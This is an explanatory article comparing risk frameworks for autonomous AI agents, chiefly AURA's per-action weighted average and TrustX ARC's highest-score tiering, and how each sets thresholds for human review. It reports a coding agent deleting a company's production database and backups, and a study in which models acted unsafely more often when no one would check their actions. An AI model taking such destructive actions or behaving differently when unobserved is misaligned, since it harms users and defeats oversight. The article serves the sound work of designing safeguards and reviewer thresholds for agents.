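# Risk assessment frameworks for autonomous AI agents and the threshold for human review

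## What a risk framework for AI agents has to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, usually by calling software tools such as a customer database or a payment service. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle internal IT requests. A risk assessment framework for agents is a procedure for rating how much harm an agent or one of its actions could cause, and for attaching a safeguard to each rating. A framework that uses human review as a safeguard needs a review threshold, which is the minimum level of risk, or the kind of action, that requires review.

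Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of an agent. They note that OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The term can cover both a program that calls one tool on request and one that pursues an objective through many steps, so a rating has to start from what the particular system can do.

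An AI agent's mistake may change something immediately, whereas a chatbot's wrong text usually does no damage until someone reads it and acts on it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), the main difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that agents act directly on their surroundings, and humans have fewer chances to intervene.

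On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes rental-management software. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. If the same model had only written the command in a chat window, a programmer would still have had to copy and run it.

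### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's risk depends mostly on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far it decides how to act without a person's involvement. An agent can have a large action-space and little autonomy, or the reverse.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, describes a fraud-detection agent of this kind. It analyses millions of transactions a day and opens its own investigations without anyone approving its queries. But it cannot block a payment or change an account, and can only flag suspicious patterns for a human. It has high autonomy but a small action-space, and the main danger is that the customer data it reads will leak.

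The distinction matters because an organisation can adjust the two separately. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision: a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. Permissions are the other lever. At PocketOS, a credential without the right to delete might have prevented the loss, and so might a compulsory confirmation before any deletion. (The vocabulary in this literature is unsettled. Huang writes "agency" where Feng and colleagues write "autonomy", and they use "agency" for something closer to action-space.)

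### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000 gives an expected loss of $50, and so does a one-in-ten chance of losing $500. A company that could not survive a $50,000 loss would still be right to treat these risks differently, which is one reason to consider likelihood and severity separately as well as their product.

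The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts an agent's properties by whether they affect the severity or the likelihood of harm. The scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect severity. Autonomy affects likelihood, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. The framework lists access to external systems under both, because data can leak out through the connection and hostile instructions can come in.

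### Four choices

Every framework has to settle what it rates, on which dimensions, how it combines the scores and what follows from the result.

Frameworks differ in what they rate. *AURA*, by Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), rates a single action in its context. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), rates a whole agent. AIVSS, a scoring system from the software-security organisation OWASP, rates a security flaw, and the European Union's AI Act starts from how a system is used. Rating the whole agent helps an organisation choose controls before deployment, but it gives the agent's harmless lookups and its dangerous deletions the same label. Rating each action separates them, but requires an assessment every time the agent does something new.

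A risk dimension is a property a framework uses to score risk, such as reversibility or data sensitivity. Liu and colleagues use a fixed set of twelve. Satta Chiris and Mishra combine a core list with dimensions specific to the field and the action, and they assign numerical weights that set how much a dimension or a context counts in the total score.

The aggregation rule turns several scores into one. It may be an average, a product or the highest score, and the choice can decide the outcome. On a scale of 1 to 3, an agent that scores 1 on three dimensions and 3 on a fourth has an average score of 1.5 but a highest score of 3.

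Finally, a framework has to specify what each result triggers. Under Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample thresholds, which use a scale from 0 to 100, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 gets safeguards suited to its risks, and one above 60 goes to a human. In ARC, a high rating leads to stricter controls on the agent as a whole, such as third-party validation.

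A case in IMDA's framework shows the choices in a working system. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch it scored every type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The last question is unusual, since it concerns the reviewer and not the harm. The scores placed each type in a tier:

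| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

IMDA's account omits the rule Dayos used to combine the answers. Depending on that rule, a request with severe but fully reversible consequences could fall into any of the three tiers.

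### What a score of 3 means

Few organisations know both how likely each possible failure is and how much harm it would do. In many frameworks, assessors therefore rate each risk on a short scale, such as ARC's scale of 1 to 3. For blast radius, the number of people or systems a mistake can affect, 1 means a single user or a small scope, 2 means a team or department, and 3 means the whole enterprise or the public.

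Scores like these are ordinal, meaning they rank cases without measuring the distances between them. A 3 ranks above a 2, but it doesn't necessarily mean 50% more risk. For example, in a company of 5,000 people with departments of 20, going from one user to a department multiplies the number of people affected by 20, while going from a department to the whole company multiplies it by 250.

An average treats those steps as equal. Take two agents scored on two dimensions, one with a 2 and a 2, the other with a 1 and a 3. Both average 2. Now keep the order of the three grades and change only the numbers attached to them:

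| Numbers for low, medium, high | Agent with two mediums | Agent with a low and a high |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.5 |

The agents are the same in every row, but which of them looks riskier depends on how the designer happened to space the scale.

Taking the highest score avoids this problem because only the order of the grades matters, so the agent with a high grade ranks first in all three rows. However, an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s gets the same rating as an agent with twelve 3s. Using this rule also means assuming that a 3 is equally serious on every dimension.

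Multiplying risk scores is no safer than averaging them. Huang multiplies a score for what an agent can do with data (1 for reading, 2 for writing, 3 for both) by a score from 1 to 3 for its autonomy. The fraud-detection agent gets 1 × 3 = 3, while an agent that can write, but only with human approval, gets 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang argues in the same article that the fraud-detection agent is less risky because it cannot change anything. Since the scores are only ranks, the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the formula to Huang's judgement.

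The difficulty remains when scores are decimals, as in AURA, where a language model assigns each score on a scale from 0 to 1. An organisation would still have to check against actual outcomes whether an action scored 0.6 carries twice the risk of one scored 0.3, even though the scale looks more exact than a choice among three grades. Averages can still sort cases roughly, but a fixed threshold on an average is worth testing first on cases whose risk people already agree about.

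### What the person does

If a risk rating calls for human involvement, the designer has to decide when a person gets involved. The designer can require a person to approve an action before it happens (human in the loop), have a person watch the agent act and be able to intervene (human on the loop), or have a person examine a record of the actions afterwards (audit). *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, lists the powers of a human on the loop as interrupting, overriding and taking back control.

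Monitoring, audit and prior approval suit different kinds of harm. Monitoring helps only if the supervisor can react before the damage is complete, and the nine seconds at PocketOS left little time for that. Audit makes sense where people can reverse a mistake, which is why Dayos relies on a biweekly audit for its first tier. Prior approval protects best against irreversible actions, but it takes the most time. Casper and colleagues conclude that approving each action becomes impossible for humans as agents carry out longer chains of actions.

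Frameworks often describe the degree of human involvement as a level of autonomy. Liu and colleagues trace such scales to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Feng and colleagues define five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow |
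| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes, often without a way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, reject or supply missing credentials |
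| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The phrase "human in the loop" is on its own a poor guide to how much a person sees, because it can describe either an operator who directs every step or an approver who hears from the agent once a day. A review threshold matters most at Level 4, where the agent proceeds alone except for consequential actions, and someone has to define those actions in advance. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since an agent told to ask before any consequential action may still fail to recognise one.

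### Two errors

A threshold for human review can err by letting a harmful action through or by holding up a harmless one. Holding up a harmless action delays work and takes a reviewer's time. Each case looks minor, but this error happens far more often than the other because most actions are harmless.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A low threshold sends 200 actions to a reviewer, including nine of the harmful ones, so one harmful action goes through and 191 harmless ones wait. A higher threshold sends only 50, including six of the harmful ones, so four go through and 44 harmless ones wait. Raising the threshold therefore avoids 147 needless reviews a day but lets three more harmful actions through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the reviews are and how much harm the mistakes do. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error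 by increasing the other, but a better risk score could reduce both.

These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful action on the list. The detection rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, can fall as requests pile up. If a reviewer tired by 200 requests a day catches only two in three harmful actions, the low threshold stops six. The high threshold also stops six if the reviewer has only 50 requests a day and is alert enough to catch every harmful action among them.

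## AURA: averaging risk scores for each action

AURA (Agent aUtonomy Risk Assessment) is an open-source Python framework that scores an agent's actions one at a time. Satta Chiris and Mishra published it in October 2025. Developers can build it into an agent so that it runs before any consequential step, or use its web interface to score planned actions while designing the agent.

An assessment has seven steps. The examples come from the paper's case study, a web agent that creates accounts and fills in forms for its user.

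1. Split the agent's work into actions, such as choosing between logging in and signing up, or submitting a form with personal data.
2. Read the context. Here the website is untrusted and nobody has verified the user's identity.
3. Choose the risk dimensions: consent, autonomy, reversibility, cascading impact and privacy.
4. Have a language model, or a person, score each dimension from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the scores into one number, called gamma.
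6. Select a mitigation, meaning a safeguard such as a confirmation prompt.
7. Record the action, its scores and its mitigation for reuse and audit.

### The gamma score

The formula for gamma is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ (w × s)

The sum runs over every pair of a context and a dimension. For each pair, s is the score and w is the weight. Dividing by the total of the weights puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

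normalised γ = 100 × Σ (w × s) / Σ w

Normalised gamma is therefore a weighted average. Suppose a simplified sign-up has two contexts and two dimensions:

| Context | Dimension | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted website | Privacy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Untrusted website | Reversibility | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Unverified user | Privacy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Unverified user | Reversibility | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

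The weights add up to 1 and the last column to 0.56, so normalised gamma is 56. The untrusted website accounts for 0.42 of the 0.56, or 75% of the risk. AURA can display these shares as a bar chart, which helps a developer see that avoiding untrusted sites would reduce the risk more than verifying users.

Different sets of scores can have the same average, so AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and it is 0 when all the scores are equal. A concentration coefficient expresses the unevenness on a scale from 0 to 100.

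### Choosing dimensions and weights

Satta Chiris and Mishra drew their dimensions from a comparison of 11 governance frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and guidance on model risk from the accounting firm KPMG. Several themes in these documents are duties of an organisation and need some adapting before they apply to a single action. Auditability, for example, concerns whether a company can reconstruct what happened, not how much damage one form submission could do.

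An organisation can adapt AURA to a particular use by adding dimensions and changing the weights of dimensions and contexts. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest a split of 50% universal, 40% field-specific and 10% action-specific dimensions. With ten equally weighted dimensions, a hospital might use five universal ones such as privacy, four medical ones such as patient safety, and one specific to the action, such as the risk of sending a prescription to the wrong pharmacy. Satta Chiris and Mishra leave ready-made weights for healthcare, finance, education and law to future work, so for now each adopter must choose its own.

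### What a score triggers

The web agent's sign-up scores 58, well above 30, where automatic approval ends in the sample bands, and just below the threshold of 60 for human review. Consent scores highest, at 0.80, followed by autonomy at 0.72 and reversibility at 0.55. AURA makes the agent pause, ask the user which email address to use for this site, and require a one-time code or similar check if the user is unverified. The middle band can therefore also involve a human, but here the user answers a specific question, whereas above 60 the case goes to a reviewer.

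The case study omits the weights and the two lower scores, so a reader can't recompute the 58. If the five dimensions counted equally, the missing scores would average about 0.42, and raising the consent score from 0.80 to 0.95 would lift gamma from 58 to 61 and send the sign-up to a reviewer. The outcome for an action this close to a boundary depends on small differences in a language model's judgement.

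The paper is also inconsistent about what happens at the upper boundary. A rule in its table of default mitigations blocks an action when gamma reaches 60, but its sample bands escalate the action instead, which lets it go ahead if a reviewer approves it. A team that adopts AURA has to choose between the two.

AURA can also send an action to human review regardless of its band, so an action with a gamma of 20 could still reach a reviewer. This happens when past gamma scores vary widely, when AURA's memory holds few similar actions, when the scores for different contexts conflict, or when a stored rule requires review. AURA then asks open-ended questions about the unclear part, such as how much a dimension should count, and uses the answers to rescore the action.

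### Reusing earlier scores

Scoring every action from scratch would be slow and expensive, so AURA keeps a memory of earlier assessments. It converts each action into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the action's meaning, and searches for stored actions with similar embeddings. If it finds an exact match, it reuses the old score and mitigations. For a near match, it rescores only what differs in the context. If nothing is similar enough, a person or a language model scores the whole action.

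Reusing scores relies on similar descriptions having similar risks, which is not always true. "Delete the test database" and "delete the production database" differ by one word. AURA scores both correctly only if it detects the difference in context and rescores the affected dimensions. If it missed the difference, it would give the dangerous deletion the harmless one's score.

The memory also stores users' preferences. If someone consistently approves sign-ups after a notification, AURA can let later low-risk sign-ups proceed without asking. This reduces interruptions, but repeated approvals are weak evidence of safety if the user approved them without reading. AURA offers some protection by letting people inspect, edit and delete stored entries, and the preferences in the paper's example expire after 180 days.

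### One severe risk among several small ones

Suppose an agent is about to delete the only copy of a research dataset. The data contain nothing personal, no other system uses them, and the user has asked for a general clean-up. A scorer might give reversibility 1.0 and the other four dimensions 0.1 each. With equal weights, gamma is 100 × (1.0 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 28, and the deletion goes ahead automatically.

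The problem grows as an organisation adds dimensions:

| Number of equally weighted dimensions | Gamma with one score of 1.0 and the rest 0.1 | Sample band | Scores of 1.0 needed to exceed 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | Mitigate | 2 |
| 5 | 28 | Approve | 3 |
| 10 | 19 | Approve | 6 |
| 20 | 14.5 | Approve | 12 |

A more thorough assessment thus makes a single severe risk harder to see. Reweighting helps only if someone knows in advance which dimension will matter. In the five-dimension case, that dimension would need about 56% of the total weight for the deletion to reach a reviewer.

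Statisticians who build country rankings call this property of averages compensability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that a surplus on one dimension can offset a deficit on another. The weights then determine how much extra privacy makes up for a given increase in irreversibility, even if the designer meant them only to express importance. The handbook recommends a method without such trade-offs when a gain on one goal cannot make up for a loss on another.

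*Step 6 Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the point with food. One dish scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, and another scores 1 for safety and 10 for taste. Both average 5.5, which ranks them above a dish that scores 5 on both. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, puts the unsafe dish last, at 3.2.

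Applying a geometric mean directly to AURA's scores would make the problem worse, because low scores pull a geometric mean down, and in AURA a low score means low risk. The dataset deletion's risk score would fall from 28 to 16. A designer would first have to subtract each risk score from 1 to get a safety score. Reversibility would then have a safety score of 0, which would make the geometric mean 0 and the overall risk score 100.

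Another alternative is to treat one factor differently from the rest. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by agents, multiplies a weighted sum of the other factors by irreversibility. A fully reversible action therefore scores 0 however many records it touches, on the reasoning that it cannot cause a loss anyone could claim for. Liu and colleagues rate the whole agent as high-risk if any single score is high, so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset a severe risk.

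Another framework shares AURA's weakness. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a similar score for skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, and a weighted sum of the ratings gives a score from 0 to 10. A skill with the maximum rating for both irreversibility and blast radius, and 0 for everything else, scores 3.9, which the framework labels "Benign".

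If the five scores contain independent random errors, averaging partly cancels them out, while a rule based on the highest score is sensitive to a single mistaken 1.0. But the scores in AURA usually come from one model, and averaging does not reduce an error that the model makes on every dimension.

The measures of unevenness detect the problem in the dataset example, where the variance is 0.13 and the concentration coefficient is 72. The coefficient means that the standard deviation, 0.36, is 72% of 0.5, the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1. By the paper's interpretation of variance, such an uneven profile calls for review. But the sample bands use only gamma, and the description of the review triggers specifies no variance threshold for human review. An organisation could use AURA's custom rules to address this, for example by escalating every action that has any score above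 0.8.

Relying on variance alone would be a mistake, because it measures how much the scores differ across dimensions rather than how uncertain they are. The sign-up agent's output lists its variance of 0.07 under "uncertainty", but a model with no information about an action's risk might give every dimension 0.5, which produces a variance of 0. The dataset deletion has a high variance although nobody doubts that it is irreversible.

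### Actions that are harmful together

Scoring actions separately can also hide a risk that builds up over several steps. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends its contents to an outside address. Each step may look reasonable, but together they leak the data. AURA's cascading-impact dimension addresses this only if the scorer foresees the second step when assessing the first.

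*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the whole task a risk budget. Each risky step uses part of the budget, so a step that would have been allowed at the start may be refused later. The method also estimates a range of possible outcomes for each step and gives the worst ones extra weight, because averaging over outcomes can hide a rare disaster, just as averaging over dimensions can.

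In their tests with Llama3-70B, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 45.5% of the time without a defence, 34.5% with the best competing defence, and 14.0% with theirs. The agent also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks, 58.3% compared with 55.5%. These results are for the whole method, so we can't tell from them how much the shared budget contributed.

### A language model as the scorer

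AURA uses one language model to judge the actions of another, and both may misunderstand the same situation. To address this, Satta Chiris and Mishra let people adjust scores and weights, answer AURA's questions about uncertain cases and edit its memory. A detailed output mode also provides a justification for each score.

This works for cases that a person reviews. But if the model confidently gives a dangerous action a low score, AURA approves the action and can store the score in memory and apply it to similar actions later. The safeguard therefore depends on how often the model is confidently wrong.

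The evidence on model judges is mixed. *Chain of Risk* (2026) rated the safety of models' reasoning and answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Model judges and humans gave the same rating to 84.7% of reasoning traces and 86.7% of answers. Two humans agreed with each other slightly less often, on 80.9% and 84.3%. The comparison used 80 examples of text, which is easier to judge than an action whose consequences depend on a company's systems.

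*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, compared a model judge's scores with those of three experts on a scale from 0 to 100. On one of its two sets of items, the judge underestimated the danger most on the items the experts rated most dangerous. The paper therefore relies on the order of the judge's scores and avoids comparing their absolute values. AURA's bands depend on the absolute values, because the difference between 55 and 65 determines whether a person reviews the action. The experts' average scores on the same set of items also differed (62.9, 62.1 and 51.2), so a judge that perfectly matched one expert could still put an action in a different band than another expert would.

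Models can also give scores that are too lenient or overconfident. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models graded written assessments of merchants' risk an average of 0.46 points higher than the consensus of 26 payment experts. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), which the AURA paper cites, tested 17 then-current models on prediction tasks with known outcomes and found that those trained to follow instructions gave overconfident risk scores.

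*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a system in which a model estimates both the risk of a request and its own uncertainty. The system sends the request to a security officer if either exceeds a threshold. This approach would suit AURA and separates doubt from risk more clearly than AURA's variance does, but over-confidence also weakens it, because a model that is wrongly sure of its score will report little uncertainty.

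Satta Chiris and Mishra also intend agents to use AURA to assess themselves. But an agent may recognise a risk and go ahead anyway, as Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) found in *AURA-Eval*, an unrelated project. They gave 20 models unfinished tasks and examined each model's next thought and action. Models that noticed the risk tended to act more safely, but not always. When the researchers changed a scenario so that nobody would check the action before it took effect, 52.3% of the previously safe cases became unsafe. A self-assessing agent therefore needs a gate outside its control, so that a score of 70 stops the action whatever the agent decides. Such a gate is possible because AURA's mitigations can be executable code.

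### Evidence for the bands

The paper's evidence for AURA is mainly the sign-up case. Satta Chiris and Mishra list fewer unintended registrations and less data leakage among AURA's benefits, but give no counts with and without it. The appendix, a guide to the software's commands, includes one that compares AURA's results with a file of labelled actions. A validation study would therefore be easy to run, but the appendix reports none against expert labels or past incidents. In a description of a conference talk, Satta Chiris says the framework came out of research and production deployments at the University of Exeter, but gives no results.

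The boundaries at 30 and 60 are sample values that adopters can change, and the case study doesn't test them. Nothing so far shows that an action scoring below 30 is safe enough to run without review.

An organisation could check this itself by having people label a random sample of the actions AURA approved. If they found no harmful actions in a sample of about 300, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved actions were harmful. That rate may be tolerable for newsletter sign-ups but not for deletions.

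Hossain and colleagues went further with NEXUS, which checks an agent's plan before execution. They trained a statistical model on labelled plans and adjusted its scores to within an average of 1.3 percentage points of how often plans were actually unsafe. They then chose thresholds on a separate set of 63 plans. The score raised the share of plans that got the right response (allow, block, confirm or revise) from 37% to 64%, but fixed rules alone detected unsafe plans equally well.

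The plans in that test were synthetic. NEXUS did much worse on a benchmark where harmful and harmless requests used the same tools, because it examines the structure of a plan, not what the user wants. A language model can read the request, which is a good reason to keep one as a scorer despite its errors.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) shows how to set a threshold for a scorer of that kind. It uses human-labelled cases to find how uncertain a model judge can be before its error rate exceeds a chosen limit. Above that threshold, the judge searches the web for more information, and if it is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The error limit is guaranteed only while new cases resemble the labelled ones, so a company that gives its agent a new tool would have to label new examples before relying on the old threshold.

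## TrustX ARC: letting the worst score decide

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (TrustX ARC) rates a whole agent before deployment, and a single high score puts the agent in the highest risk tier. This avoids the main weakness of AURA's average, which can hide one severe risk among several small ones. Liu and colleagues published the framework in July 2026 with the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that helps companies govern AI systems. The institute's *TrustX for Finance* (2026) lists U.S. Bank and NatWest as founding members of a programme that adapts the framework's twelve-dimension model to finance.

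### Twelve dimensions and three tiers

An assessor scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* sorts them into four groups of three: the agent's power to decide, its authority and reach, its persistence and control, and its access to data. The table follows that order.

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
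|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human must approve every action | The agent acts and a human can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | The task at hand | A domain or business function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained workflows with possible domino effects | Continuous autonomous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read or advise | Create or modify content | Full authority to execute transactions |
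| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partially reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
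| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the company's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | No aggregation | Limited aggregation | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths |

Temporal coupling is the extent to which one action triggers others, so that a mistake can compound. Aggregation risk is the danger that harmless pieces of information become sensitive when the agent combines them. Egress paths are the routes data can leave by.

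The assessor also chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The tier then follows from the scores and the level:

| Tier | Condition | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any score of 3, or autonomy Level 5 | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting, possibly board approval before deployment |
| Medium | A highest score of 2, or an average of at least 1.5 | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
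| Low | All scores 1 and an average below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs, basic human oversight |

Autonomy Levels 3 and 4 can also raise a borderline agent from low to medium. A final checklist covers matters such as personal data, payments and credit decisions. The answers affect which controls the tool recommends but do not change the tier.

Liu and colleagues apply the rule to a decision-support system, which gives advice while a human makes the final decision. They score it 1 on eight dimensions and 2 on decision scope, blast radius and aggregation risk. They give it a 3 on data sensitivity because some of these systems use regulated medical or financial data. The total is 8 + 6 + 3 = 17. The average is 17 / 12 = 1.42, which is below 1.5, but the single 3 still puts the system in the high tier.

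They score seven types of agent in this way. The scores are illustrations of typical deployments, not assessments of real products.

| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Average | Number of 3s | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 5 | 2.33 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using | 3 | 2.08 | 2 | High |
| Physical, such as a self-driving car | 5 | 1.92 | 4 | High |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 1.42 | 1 | High |
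| Transactions and commerce | 3 | 1.25 | 0 | Medium |
| Coding autocomplete | 1 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |

### What the average adds

The rule includes the average of the twelve scores, but the average never changes a result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and any such score already makes the agent medium or high. Liu and colleagues keep the average because they believe it separates medium from low, but the highest score already does that.

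The adjustment for borderline cases is nearly as redundant. It could matter only for an agent with twelve scores of 1 and an autonomy level of 3 or 4. But an autonomy score of 1 means that a human approves every action, which contradicts both levels.

None of the seven profiles reaches the low tier, because an agent must score 1 on every dimension to qualify. An agent is ruled out if it remembers the current conversation, reads an internal document, or acts even once without approval. The low tier is therefore little help to a company that wants to know where it can stop reviewing, since a person already approves every action of the agents in it.

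The rule puts few combinations of scores below the top tier. Of the 531,441 possible combinations, one is low, 4,095 are medium and 527,345 (about 99%) are high. The share of real agents rated high would be much smaller, because real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations.

### The transaction agent

The medium rating for transaction agents seems inconsistent with the rubric. Liu and colleagues define these agents as ones that can execute financial or commercial actions, such as purchases, payments and claims. Under the rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for action authority, but the profile gives transaction agents a 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. Correcting that score would raise the total from 15 to 17, the same as for decision support, and move the agent to the high tier. The profile also gives reversibility a 1, although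 a company cannot always get a payment back.

Liu and colleagues say that medium is arguably the lowest defensible tier for a customer-facing transaction agent, and that extra capabilities would easily raise it. The example still shows a weakness of the highest-score rule. When an agent has only one serious risk, its tier depends entirely on whether the assessor scores that dimension correctly. If the scores were averaged, the same mistake would change the result by 2 / 12, or 0.17.

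### Is the rule too strict?

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive. Their example is ambient voice technology, which drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations in Britain's National Health Service. They credit it with drastically improving clinical efficiency, though it has high-risk features. If every such product falls in the top tier, organisations may decide that trying one is not worth the trouble.

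TrustX ARC argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. It also predicts that strict classification will help innovation in the long run, because developers who learn of a serious risk early can build safeguards around it, and products that ignore governance will not survive once binding laws arrive.

The reply is a good argument against averaging, but the objection is also about cost. On cost, the reply relies on a prediction about innovation, and the paper gives no evidence for it.

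The more dimensions a highest-score rule covers, the more agents it puts in the high tier. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, independently of the others. With five dimensions, 41% of agents would be in the high tier. With twelve it would be 72%, and with twenty 88%. Adding dimensions to an average would instead dilute a severe risk.

The top tier is less useful for setting priorities when many agents are in it. The decision-support system has one 3 and the autonomous agent has four, but both face the same class of controls. The physical agent's tier would change only if it lost all four of its 3s and dropped below Level 5, so fixing three of them would leave it in the same tier. Ranking the agents within the tier by their number of 3s would help.

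Another option is to limit automatic promotion to the dimensions where a 3 is always serious. Under the automatic rule, an agent that reads public news and remembers for years which topics its user likes is put in the same tier as a surgical robot because it scores a 3 for persistence. Excluding persistence from the rule would fix this case, but the rule would then miss an agent whose long-term memory is dangerous.

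Going back to an average would create a worse problem. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a weighted average of four scores from 1 to 3, for autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how readily the system's policy changes. Its provisional threshold for mandatory controls is 2.5. With equal weights, a system that scores 3 for both reversibility and blast radius, and 1 for the rest, averages 2.0, so the controls would not be mandatory. In TrustX ARC, either 3 would have been enough to require such controls.

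### Subjective scores and changing agents

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may score the same agent differently, despite the detailed rubric. Assessors can interpret phrases such as "limited aggregation" differently. The highest-score rule magnifies the problem because one excessive score is enough to change the tier. If assessors had a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, independently of the others, 46% of the agents that deserved no 3s would end up in the high tier. Having two people score the same agents separately would show how often their tiers differ, but the paper reports no such test.

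The other main limitation they admit is that a classification describes an agent only at the time of assessment. *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, by Saxena, one of the framework's three authors, describes how payment agents outgrew their classifications. The agents began by flagging anomalies for a human to act on. Companies then relaxed the confirmation requirements because the agents were reliable, gave them more autonomy because the business case was good, and connected them to new services. Each change was reasonable, but after eighteen months the agents had the authority of a high-risk system while still being governed like a cautious pilot.

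TrustX ARC's remedy is to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. The Responsible AI Institute advises companies to decide in advance which changes require reassessment, before anyone has a reason to argue that nothing important has changed. This works for changes the company makes itself, but Saxena points out that a vendor can update a model or alter a connected service without the company knowing, in which case nobody would think to reassess the agent.

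### From a tier to a review rule

TrustX ARC assigns one tier to the whole agent, so an organisation still has to decide which of the agent's actions need human review. For example, a tool-using agent might look up exchange rates and also send customer records to an outside supplier. TrustX ARC rates this agent as high-risk. Reviewing every action would waste time on exchange-rate lookups, and third-party validation before launch would not stop the agent from sending a batch of records to the wrong supplier.

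Saxena's *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams* leaves the organisation to decide which actions require approval or override. In its case study, a financial institution drew the line by type of action, allowing its AI to retrieve and synthesise information but not to approve transactions. TrustX ARC is one of three planned parts of the TrustX framework. The second part defines guardrails and documentation, and the third measures an agent's behaviour continuously.

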